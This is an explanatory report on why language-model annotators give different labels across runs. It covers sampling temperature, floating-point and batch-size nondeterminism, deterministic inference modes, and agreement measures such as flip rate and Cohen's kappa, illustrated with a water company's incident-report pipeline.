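# How reliable are language models at annotation and knowledge extraction? Variation between runs and how tracing detects it

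## What is a language-model annotator, and what makes one reliable?

Annotation means assigning a text one or more labels from a given set of categories, such as whether a tweet supports or opposes a law, or whether a news article concerns taxes. Knowledge extraction means turning text into structured records, such as the people and machines a document mentions and the relations between them. Researchers and companies long paid people to do this work, using trained coders with a written codebook or crowd workers, who do small tasks online for a few cents each. Since 2023, many of them have instead used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model needs only an instruction in ordinary language and costs very little per text, but it may label some texts differently when it is run on them again.

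### From tokens to a label

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It has no built-in operation for choosing a category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that produce a label. A program joins the coding rules, any background, the question, the text and the permitted labels into one long input. (This report calls the user's instructions the prompt.) The model turns that input into a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the input and repeats until the answer is complete, even when the answer reads like a reasoned judgement.

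Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. Suppose a water company sorts its incident reports into six categories, and one report reads: "Night operator restarted pump 4 after the controller froze. Lower bay flooded." The model might give "software fault" a probability of 0.48, "operator error" 0.46 and the other four categories the remaining 0.06. At temperature zero the report should get "software fault" every time, although small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still change the result. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are, it gets "operator error" in about 46 runs out of 100. A text like this one, with two categories almost equally likely, is called a boundary text. Temperature hardly matters for a report of a burst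 pipe that has a probability of 0.99 on a single category.

The model's output is still text, and a data table needs a category. A parser, often just a few lines of code, makes the conversion, and its rules can change the label even when the output is the same. If the output is "Software fault, although operator error contributed", a parser that takes the first category name records a software fault. One that takes the last records an operator error, and one that requires an exact match records nothing. Camuffo and colleagues list this kind of extraction as one of five sources of unstable annotation. When a study needs only one label, they recommend restricting the output to a single permitted token.

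Camuffo and colleagues sort outputs into three levels. The simplest is a single label from a fixed set. The next is several fields at once, such as a category, a severity score and a yes or no on injuries. Fields can depend on each other, as when percentages have to add up to 100, so that a change in one forces a change in another. At the third level, the extracted text is itself the data: a quotation, a list of entities, or facts in the form of triples (subject, relation, object), such as "controller, operates, pump 4". Because there is no fixed list of answers at this level, two runs can differ in which facts appear, where a quotation begins and ends, and how the same thing is spelled.

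### One pipeline and two kinds of variation

Many projects chain these outputs into a pipeline, a program of several steps in which the output of one step is the input of the next. The water company's pipeline has four steps:

1. Split each incident report into passages of a few sentences.
2. Extract the entities in each passage and give each one a type: equipment, person, place or organisation.
3. Merge duplicates, so that "pump 4", "P-4" and "the no. 4 pump" become one entity.
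4. Give each report one of six categories, using its text and its merged entities: equipment failure, software fault, operator error, maintenance lapse, outside cause, or other.

A difference in one step can change the results of later steps. If step 2 misses the controller in one run, step 4 receives a list with an operator and a pump but no controller, and "operator error" becomes more likely even if step 4 has no randomness. Finding where a changed category began therefore requires a record of the intermediate steps. A trace is the ordered record of the steps of one execution, with their inputs, outputs and settings. A span is the entry in a trace for one step. *Traces*, a documentation page from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, calls the step a "unit of work".

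A configuration is everything the user fixes before starting: the model version, the prompt, the categories, the settings, how many texts go into each request, and the parsing rules. A run is one complete execution of a configuration on a set of texts. If the company runs its pipeline on Monday and again on Tuesday with nothing changed, and 30 of 1,000 reports switch category, those switches are run-to-run variation. On Wednesday it rewords the prompt, and 120 reports differ from Tuesday's. Most of that difference is probably configuration variation, but some of those reports would have switched even with the old prompt. One run per prompt isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variation.

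The distinction is also less clear when a provider updates a model without changing its name, because the company using it then has a different configuration without having changed anything itself. Camuffo and colleagues list this drift as a source of instability.

### Always the same, always wrong

Neuendorf (2025), in *Reliability and Validity*, defines reliability as the extent to which a measuring procedure gives the same results on repeated trials. Validity is the extent to which it captures the intended concept and nothing else. Random error, from a coding slip or an ambiguous instruction for example, threatens reliability, while nonrandom error, or bias, threatens validity.

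An annotator that labels every incident report "equipment failure" would be perfectly reliable, since a hundred runs would give identical results, but its labels would be useless. Someone would have to compare the labels with the reports to discover this, because repeated runs would only show that the labels stay the same.

Some language models are milder versions of this annotator. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. They ran the comparisons at temperature zero, repeated them three to five times, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. For Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share differed from half by about 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively, yet each model's agreement with itself across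 repeats was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the first answer would also get a perfect score on repetition.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If every text has one correct category and two runs differ on 10 per cent of the texts, at least one run is wrong on each of those texts, so their average error rate is at least 5 per cent. Two runs that agree on every text can have any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) similarly conclude in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that low stability is a good sign that accuracy will also be low, whereas an annotator with high stability may be consistently right or consistently wrong. A repeat run is therefore a cheap first test that can rule out a configuration before anyone pays for hand-labelled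 data.

### What content analysis asks of coders

Social scientists faced this problem with people long before machines. In content analysis, human coders turn texts into data by applying written instructions. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes the worry that the data may reflect the coders' quirks rather than properties of the texts on which others could agree.

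Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three tests. Stability is a coder's agreement with their own earlier coding of the same documents. Replicability is agreement between different coders who apply the same instructions to the same documents. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but trusted standards rarely exist, and a complete one would make the coding unnecessary. Stability is the weakest, because a coder can repeat the same misreading every time. Krippendorff therefore settles on replicability and requires coders to work independently, using only the written instructions. Letting them discuss hard cases raises the measured agreement but doesn't make the data easier for outsiders to reproduce.

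Barrie and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. They treat rerunning a prompt as the same coder coding a text again, and rewording the prompt as bringing in another coder. The second comparison is looser, because rewording changes the instructions given to the same model, whereas Krippendorff's test gives the same instructions to a different coder. Giving one codebook to several different models is closer to Krippendorff's test, though models can share biases too. Camuffo and colleagues distinguish reliability within a configuration, across prompts and across models.

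People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven functions. The expert did this three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance given the label frequencies. For three families of language models, with ten runs each, agreement between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.85. The expert had written the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low figures. But the study had only one expert and an unusually interpretive task, and the models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert's were weeks or months apart. Shvets therefore compares the two levels of agreement only qualitatively.

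### Two studies of one model in 2023

The case for using language models as annotators gained momentum with *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks ranged from marking a text as relevant or irrelevant to choosing among fourteen ways of framing a policy. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the model gpt-3.5-turbo then labelled the texts using the same codebook. The model labelled every text four times, twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2.

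The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, and each label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's. Accuracy was measured by agreement with the students' labels on texts where two students had agreed, which excludes the texts that people found hardest. It also varied a good deal. When judging relevance, the model was right for 83 per cent of tweets by members of the US Congress but 59 per cent of a new sample of tweets about content moderation.

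Two crowd workers gave the same label 56 per cent of the time, two trained students 79 per cent, and two outputs of the model 91 per cent at temperature 1 and 97 per cent at 0.2. Gilardi and colleagues call all four figures intercoder agreement, but in Krippendorff's terms the students' figure measures replicability and the model's figures measure stability. The model's higher figures show that it repeats itself more often than two people agree, which is a much weaker result than higher agreement between different annotators would be.

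Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, examined the same model within weeks and reached far more cautious conclusions. The paper opens with a line by Laver and Garry from 2000, "Computer coding is 100 percent reliable". That was true of programs that count words from a list, and Reiss wanted to know whether it was also true of ChatGPT. The model had to sort 234 German website texts into news and not news. Reiss wrote ten versions of the instructions, ran each at temperatures of 0.25 and 1, and repeated every combination ten times, for 46,800 requests in total. Reiss measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and treated values above 0.8 as reliable. For each comparison, Reiss also checked whether taking a majority vote over repeated outputs helped.

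| What differed between the two sets of labels | Alpha, single outputs | Alpha, largest majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, temperature 0.25 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Nothing, temperature 1 | below 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Temperature, 0.25 against 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Wording, "classify" against "rate" | at most 0.6 | at most 0.6 |

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that, at low temperature, the model mostly repeated its labels when nothing changed. Reiss also varied the wording of the instructions, and the labels then changed substantially. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single outputs averaged 0.43 and never rose above 0.7. Majority voting removed most of the disagreement between the two temperatures, so much of that disagreement was random variation around the same answers. Voting did not resolve the disagreement between "classify" and "rate",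 which suggests that changing the word changed the answers themselves. Reiss did not compare the labels with human ones, so the study can't show which wording was more accurate.

Models have improved a great deal since gpt-3.5-turbo. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three of them, all doctoral students, and thirteen models labelled the texts with the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha fell to 0.28, and those models' alphas with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers, who labelled a smaller set of texts,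 agreed with the students less than the models did.

Models and people also tended to have difficulty with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student's label about 89 per cent of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66 per cent when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and coding rules, and argue that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as the model's error. Their human benchmark is low, though, because the students had no training on the tasks and never discussed hard cases. This was deliberate, so that people and models would work from the same written instructions, but a trained team would probably have agreed more.

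## Why can the same text get a different category from the same model?

A label can change between identical runs because the program picks tokens at random, or because the model's probabilities come out slightly different each time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the first intentional randomness and the second implementation randomness. Setting the temperature to zero removes the intentional randomness but not the implementation randomness. Both mostly affect boundary texts because of the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

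### From scores to a category

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only two categories are plausible and that each is a single token. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum:

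$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

The probabilities of the two categories depend only on the gap between their logits, divided by the temperature. This gap is called the margin. A text with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at temperature 1 has a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. At 0.51 and 0.49, the margin is only 0.04. The water company's report about pump 4 has almost the same margin.

The formula gives the chance that two independent runs assign different labels:

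| Temperature | Clear text: top category | Clear text: two runs differ | Near tie: top category | Near tie: two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 18% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.99998 | 0.003% | 0.55 | 49.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.98 | 3.5% |
| 0 | always chosen | 0% | always chosen | 0%, if the logits repeat exactly |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 makes the clear text almost perfectly stable but barely stabilizes the near tie. A low temperature can therefore greatly raise the average agreement between runs while boundary texts stay nearly as unstable as before. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

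Some current models don't let users set the temperature to zero, so sampling is always on. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran their language-model judges at temperature zero except for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which has an enforced temperature of 1.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The last cell of the table has a condition attached, that the logits repeat exactly. On real hardware they often don't, because the result of adding several numbers on a computer can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an example in the programming language Python, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

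- (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1

Computers usually store such numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and lets the decimal point move. Python keeps about 16 digits. Near 1e20, the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 gives 1e20, and then subtracting 1e20 gives 0. Subtracting 1e20 from 1e20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

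Language models usually run on much coarser numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.0078 just above 1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller steps, both orders give the same total.

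Each logit is the result of a long chain of such sums, so adding in a different order can shift it slightly. The greedy label changes only if these shifts close the gap between the two labels' logits, which is 2.2 for the 0.90 text and 0.04 for the 0.51 text.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four open models on four kinds of processor, put each test question in a batch with 1 to 15 others, and repeated each setting 50 times. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90 per cent had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01 per cent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 per cent had a range that reached 5 per cent. Most of the ten tokens have probabilities near zero, where there is little room to vary, so these figures understate the effect on a text near the boundary between two categories.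 The sizeable shifts were at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

The logits moved by similar amounts at all probabilities. With two tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between their logits changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is $0.25\delta$ at a probability of 0.5 but only $0.01\delta$ at 0.99. The softmax therefore reduces the effect of the noise when the model strongly prefers one token. The pattern was much the same for all four models and processors, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A larger model may still give more consistent labels, but this evidence suggests that would be because it has fewer near ties.

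Fu and colleagues expect these shifts to matter above temperature zero as well. For a single label, the effect is small compared with the variation from sampling. If a label's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.50, the expected share of runs with that label falls by one percentage point, while two sampled runs of the same text disagree half the time.

### Parallel threads or batch size?

Parallel hardware is a common explanation for why the order of the additions changes between two identical requests, though Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation misses the main cause. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many threads, and if it adds their partial results in whatever order they finish, that order can vary from run to run. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation this way, in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes.

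Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives bit-for-bit identical results, even though the GPU uses many threads and floating-point numbers. Adding results in the order they arrive requires a special operation, the atomic add, which a language model typically doesn't use when computing its next token. There are usually enough separate sums for each processor core to compute whole sums by itself. When programmers do split a sum across cores, they can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return exactly the same outputs.

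But the set of requests is almost never the same. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row across several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. For four numbers, the calculation changes from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + b) + (c + d), which changes the rounding.

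Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that the numerical result for a request can change with the size of the batch. The water company could send the pump 4 report at a busy hour and get "software fault", then send it again at night and get "operator error", with the temperature at zero both times. Other users' requests change only how the server groups its sums, and their text doesn't leak into the answer.

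Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. With standard kernels, the 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. The GPU still ran its threads in parallel, which suggests that the order in which threads finish did not cause the variation.

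The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't settle the question, because they changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size, but did not isolate the timing of threads. Later work mostly supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the current documentation of a widely used open-source program for serving models, identifies varying batch sizes as the main source of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of the same program with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across 50 trials per condition, the normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs, and the batch-invariant mode produced exactly one in every condition. Joshi and colleagues still list atomic operations and changes of hardware or software among the other possible causes, so batch size may not explain all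 the variation on every system.

### How one token changes the rest

All 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical for their first 102 tokens, which ended with "born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". These mean almost the same thing, but a model takes its own output as input for the next token. From then on it was continuing different texts, which could split again wherever another two possible tokens were almost equally likely.

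In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again while the server was handling other traffic. They compared each pair of 512-token outputs token by token. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs mismatched again almost immediately.

The position of the label in the output therefore affects how often it changes between runs. A near tie can change the label at only one token if the label comes first, but at a thousand more if the model reasons for a thousand tokens before it. As a rough illustration, if each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a one-token label would change 0.1 per cent of the time, while a thousand tokens of reasoning would differ somewhere in 63 per cent of cases. In practice the chances vary widely across tokens, and different reasoning often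 leads to the same label, so the labels would change much less often than the text.

Yuan and colleagues found both effects when they gave four models mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning, produced diverging texts on over 90 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. In one BF16 divergence, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one setting, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another.

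Yet the model's accuracy on MATH500 in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the settings. Either many of the diverging solutions reached the same answer, or gains and losses cancelled out. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, compared with 1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but the gap between the models fits the expectation that long reasoning gives small errors more chances to affect the result.

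For anyone who runs a model on their own machines, GPU type and batch size are part of the configuration, so differences between those 12 settings are configuration variation. Customers of a hosted service can't see or control these settings, so the same differences look to them like run-to-run variation.

### Do labels change only near a tie?

If this account is right, labels should change only for texts whose most likely categories have almost equal probabilities. The grading study by Rao and Callison-Burch allows a fairly clean test. One of its models, TypeSafe's Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so a difference cannot grow from one output token to the next.

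Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev judge 819 pairs, each consisting of a student's chemistry answer and a grading criterion, five times on the same day with the same model version. When they asked for the probability that the answer met the criterion, the verdict changed at least once for 2.9 per cent of pairs. When they asked Jev to choose between "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", it changed for 3.3 per cent. All the changes were on pairs whose average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of 0.5.

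Part of this is true by definition, since a yes-or-no verdict can only change if its probability crosses 0.5. But the movements were also small. No pair had, for example, a probability of 0.9 in four passes and 0.2 in the fifth, which would have broken the pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports the movements directly for a slightly later version of the model. Across 50 comparisons, each sent twice, the probability moved by 0.014 on average and 0.070 at most. Only 36 per cent of the probabilities were identical to the last bit, but no decision changed.

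The unstable verdicts are also the most likely to be wrong. On a larger set of 8,392 chemistry pairs, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev erred on 46 per cent of the pairs it scored nearest to 0.5, and on fewer than 10 per cent of those it scored at least 0.4 away. Forcing Jev to repeat its verdicts on the pairs nearest to 0.5 would make them consistent, but almost half would still be wrong.

A high probability on the final label token is weaker evidence that the label is stable across runs when the model reasons before it answers. By the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning may have pushed the probability of one category close to 1. A near tie between two ordinary words, hundreds of tokens earlier, could have decided the outcome.

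### The price of repeatable output

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. In attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, Thinking Machines Lab does this by splitting each sum into pieces of a fixed size and letting the number of pieces vary. A thousand items always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when four pieces of 250 would suit the hardware better. The kernels lose some speed because they can't adapt to the load.

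In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the serving program vLLM in its default mode, 55 seconds with unoptimised batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is still about 62 per cent longer than the default. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang's deterministic mode, though on different workloads. Gond and colleagues later measured 24 to 36 per cent lower throughput in that mode, so the same work takes 32 to 56 per cent longer. The difference may be only a minute or so for a researcher labelling a few thousand short texts on a private GPU, but a company that serves millions of requests has to buy a lot more hardware.

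Repeatable output also slows down requests from people who don't need it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which required repeatable output. Throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

Their system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking the output after the fact:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens in the ordinary fast way, with whatever batch size the load produces.
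2. The same model processes that stretch again in a pass of fixed size, so that the sums always run in the same order.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point, and throws away the rest.
4. Generation continues from there, using the stored intermediate values from the checking pass.

Checking is fast because the model can process all the tokens of a stretch at once, but generates them one by one. LLM-42 checks only requests for repeatable output. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second, within 3 per cent of the ordinary mode. When every request needed checking, the server regenerated at most 11 per cent of the tokens, and LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower. All these results are for one model with 8 billion parameters.

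A third option is to calculate at higher precision. FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token the model picks, although the order of the sums can still vary. According to Yuan and colleagues, it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and under 3.4 per cent of examples diverged.

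Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the default. They argue that a model produces a distribution over answers, and that a single fixed output hides how uncertain it was. This is a fair warning for annotation, since a pump 4 report labelled "software fault" in a hundred runs looks as certain as a report labelled "burst pipe". But the objection applies to relying on one output per text. A user can keep the arithmetic repeatable and still examine the uncertainty, by drawing several samples with different recorded seeds or by reading the label probabilities where the service provides them. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an output is to numerical noise.

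### What users can switch on now

A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and using the same seed again produces the same sequence of random choices. This makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't prevent variation in the arithmetic that produces the logits. SGLang's method calculates a fixed set of random numbers from the seed, adds one of them to each logit, and picks the token with the highest total. At any given temperature, the same logits and seed produce the same token. If a different batch has changed the logits, the method can still pick a different token when the highest totals are close.

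Users who run their own server can control both parts. SGLang has a deterministic mode that is off by default, and accepts a separate seed for each request. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, which is in beta and also off by default. It works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the page lists the validated models. vLLM also sets the seed to 0 by default, but without the batch-invariant mode this controls only the random choices.

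Hosted services offer weaker guarantees of repeatable output. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide from November 2023, describes the seed as a "best effort" and says that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a code called the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint identifies the setup on OpenAI's side, which the company may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on its cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. OpenAI may also be retiring the feature. In October 2025 a user on its developer forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reported that the newer Responses interface had no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions interface marked it as deprecated.

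Even a mode designed to give identical output needs checking on the user's own machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their hardware. They didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used, and vLLM has since extended its list of validated models. A basic check is to send the same few texts alone and then among many others, and compare the outputs character by character.

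## How is variation between runs measured?

Suppose the water company runs its pipeline ten times on the same 1,000 incident reports. The results form a table with a row for each report, a column for each run and a category in each cell. The measures below summarise this table in different ways. Each leaves out some of the information, so two measures can rank the same two configurations differently.

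Comparing the totals from each run is the easiest method but the least useful. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records for a literature review twice under nominally identical conditions. It kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, and its precision and recall barely changed. But it kept 39 records only in the first run and 55 only in the second, so its decision differed for 8.3 per cent of all records. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total, a measure of reliability has to compare the runs text by text.

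### Flip rate and total agreement

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give the same text different labels, averaged over texts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines it for language models that judge which of two answers is better, but the formula works for any label. For text $i$ with $N$ runs, where $y_{ir}$ is the label in run $r$,

$$F_i = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{r<s} \mathbb{1}[\,y_{ir} \neq y_{is}\,]$$

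The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a report gets "software fault" seven times and "operator error" three times, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, so its flip rate is 21/45, or 47 per cent.

If the model gives a text category $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected flip rate is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. For a text that gets category A with probability 0.9 and category B otherwise, this is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, so two runs differ 18 per cent of the time. The expected rate doesn't depend on the number of runs, so adding runs makes the estimate steadier without raising or lowering it on average.

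The total agreement rate is the share of texts that get the same answer in all $N$ runs. For a single text, the chance of this is $\sum_k p_k^N$, which falls with every extra run. For the same text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Number of runs | Chance that all runs agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

The text is equally unstable in every row, so total agreement rates from different numbers of runs are not comparable. A study that reports 73 per cent total agreement over three runs and one that reports 35 per cent over ten may have used equally reliable annotators.

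One rate generally can't be converted into another, because the result depends on how the instability is spread over the texts. For example, two sets of 1,000 texts could both have a flip rate of 5 per cent. In the first, 900 texts never change and 100 are equally likely to get either of two categories. In the second, every text has a probability of about 0.974 of getting its main category. Over ten runs, the total agreement rate is 90 per cent in the first set and 77 per cent in the second. Someone could review the 100 unstable texts in the first set by hand, but in the second set any of the 1,000 texts could change.

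Ayyagari separates these cases by splitting the flip rate into two factors, the share of texts whose label changes at least once and the average flip rate among those texts. In a pilot with ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at least once on about 21 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5's on about 7.5 per cent. Among those comparisons, Gemini's verdicts differed in about 33 per cent of pairs of runs and Claude's in 38 per cent. The first factor is 1 minus the total agreement rate, so it grows with the number of runs.

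The average flip rate can also be low when a few texts are very unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found mean flip rates near 14 per cent for two judge models over 29 questions, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20 per cent, and one reached 56 per cent. Ten runs that split five and five produce a rate of 56 per cent, because 25 of the 45 pairs differ, so a rate slightly above half doesn't necessarily mean that the model was less consistent than a coin flip.

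### What counts as the same answer?

Researchers must first choose whether to compare the model's full outputs or only the labels parsed from them. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports the total agreement rate both ways. TARr@N requires the raw outputs of all N runs to match character by character, while TARa@N requires only the parsed answers to match, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same.

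The rate at which runs agree can be much higher for parsed answers than for raw text. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One task asks which altered name of a band or film is funny. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2 per cent of these questions, but it did not produce ten identical texts for any of them. Only the parsed rate matters if the output is a table of categories. The raw rate matters when the next step of a pipeline reads the whole text, and it is also a more sensitive test of whether a server's deterministic mode works. Atil and colleagues warn that many of their parsing rules are hard-coded, so a different parser might give different rates from the same outputs.

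Researchers also have to decide how to count missing answers. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24 per cent of Gemini's outputs contained no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit. Ayyagari calculated each flip rate from the remaining runs, then switched to an output format that forces a valid verdict. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), in which language models assigned codes to passages of text, instead counts two empty answers as agreement. The models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages uncoded when they used their own category systems.

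The treatment of empty answers can change the flip rate noticeably. Suppose two runs both return nothing for 300 of 1,000 reports and differ on 70 of the other 700. The flip rate is 7 per cent if the empty answers count as agreement and 10 per cent if they are excluded. Empty answers belong in the comparison if the model is meant to leave irrelevant texts uncoded, because they are then coding decisions. Those caused by cut-off outputs are failures, and the study should report their rate separately.

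### Agreement beyond chance

Two runs that both say "no" to almost everything will agree on most texts even if their few "yes" labels fall on different texts. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa, for two runs, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of texts with matching labels, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each run kept its own label frequencies but distributed the labels over the texts at random.

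Suppose the water company asks whether anyone was injured in each of 1,000 incidents. Both runs answer "no" for 950 reports and "yes" for 10. They differ on the other 40, with 20 "yes" labels from each run. Agreement is 96 per cent. Each run says "yes" to 30 reports, or 3 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.31$$

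If the same 40 disagreements had occurred in a set with 480 shared "yes" labels and 480 shared "no" labels, kappa would have been 0.92. The labels in the screening study are also split almost evenly. Its two runs agreed on only 91.7 per cent of records, but kappa calculated from the counts is about 0.83.

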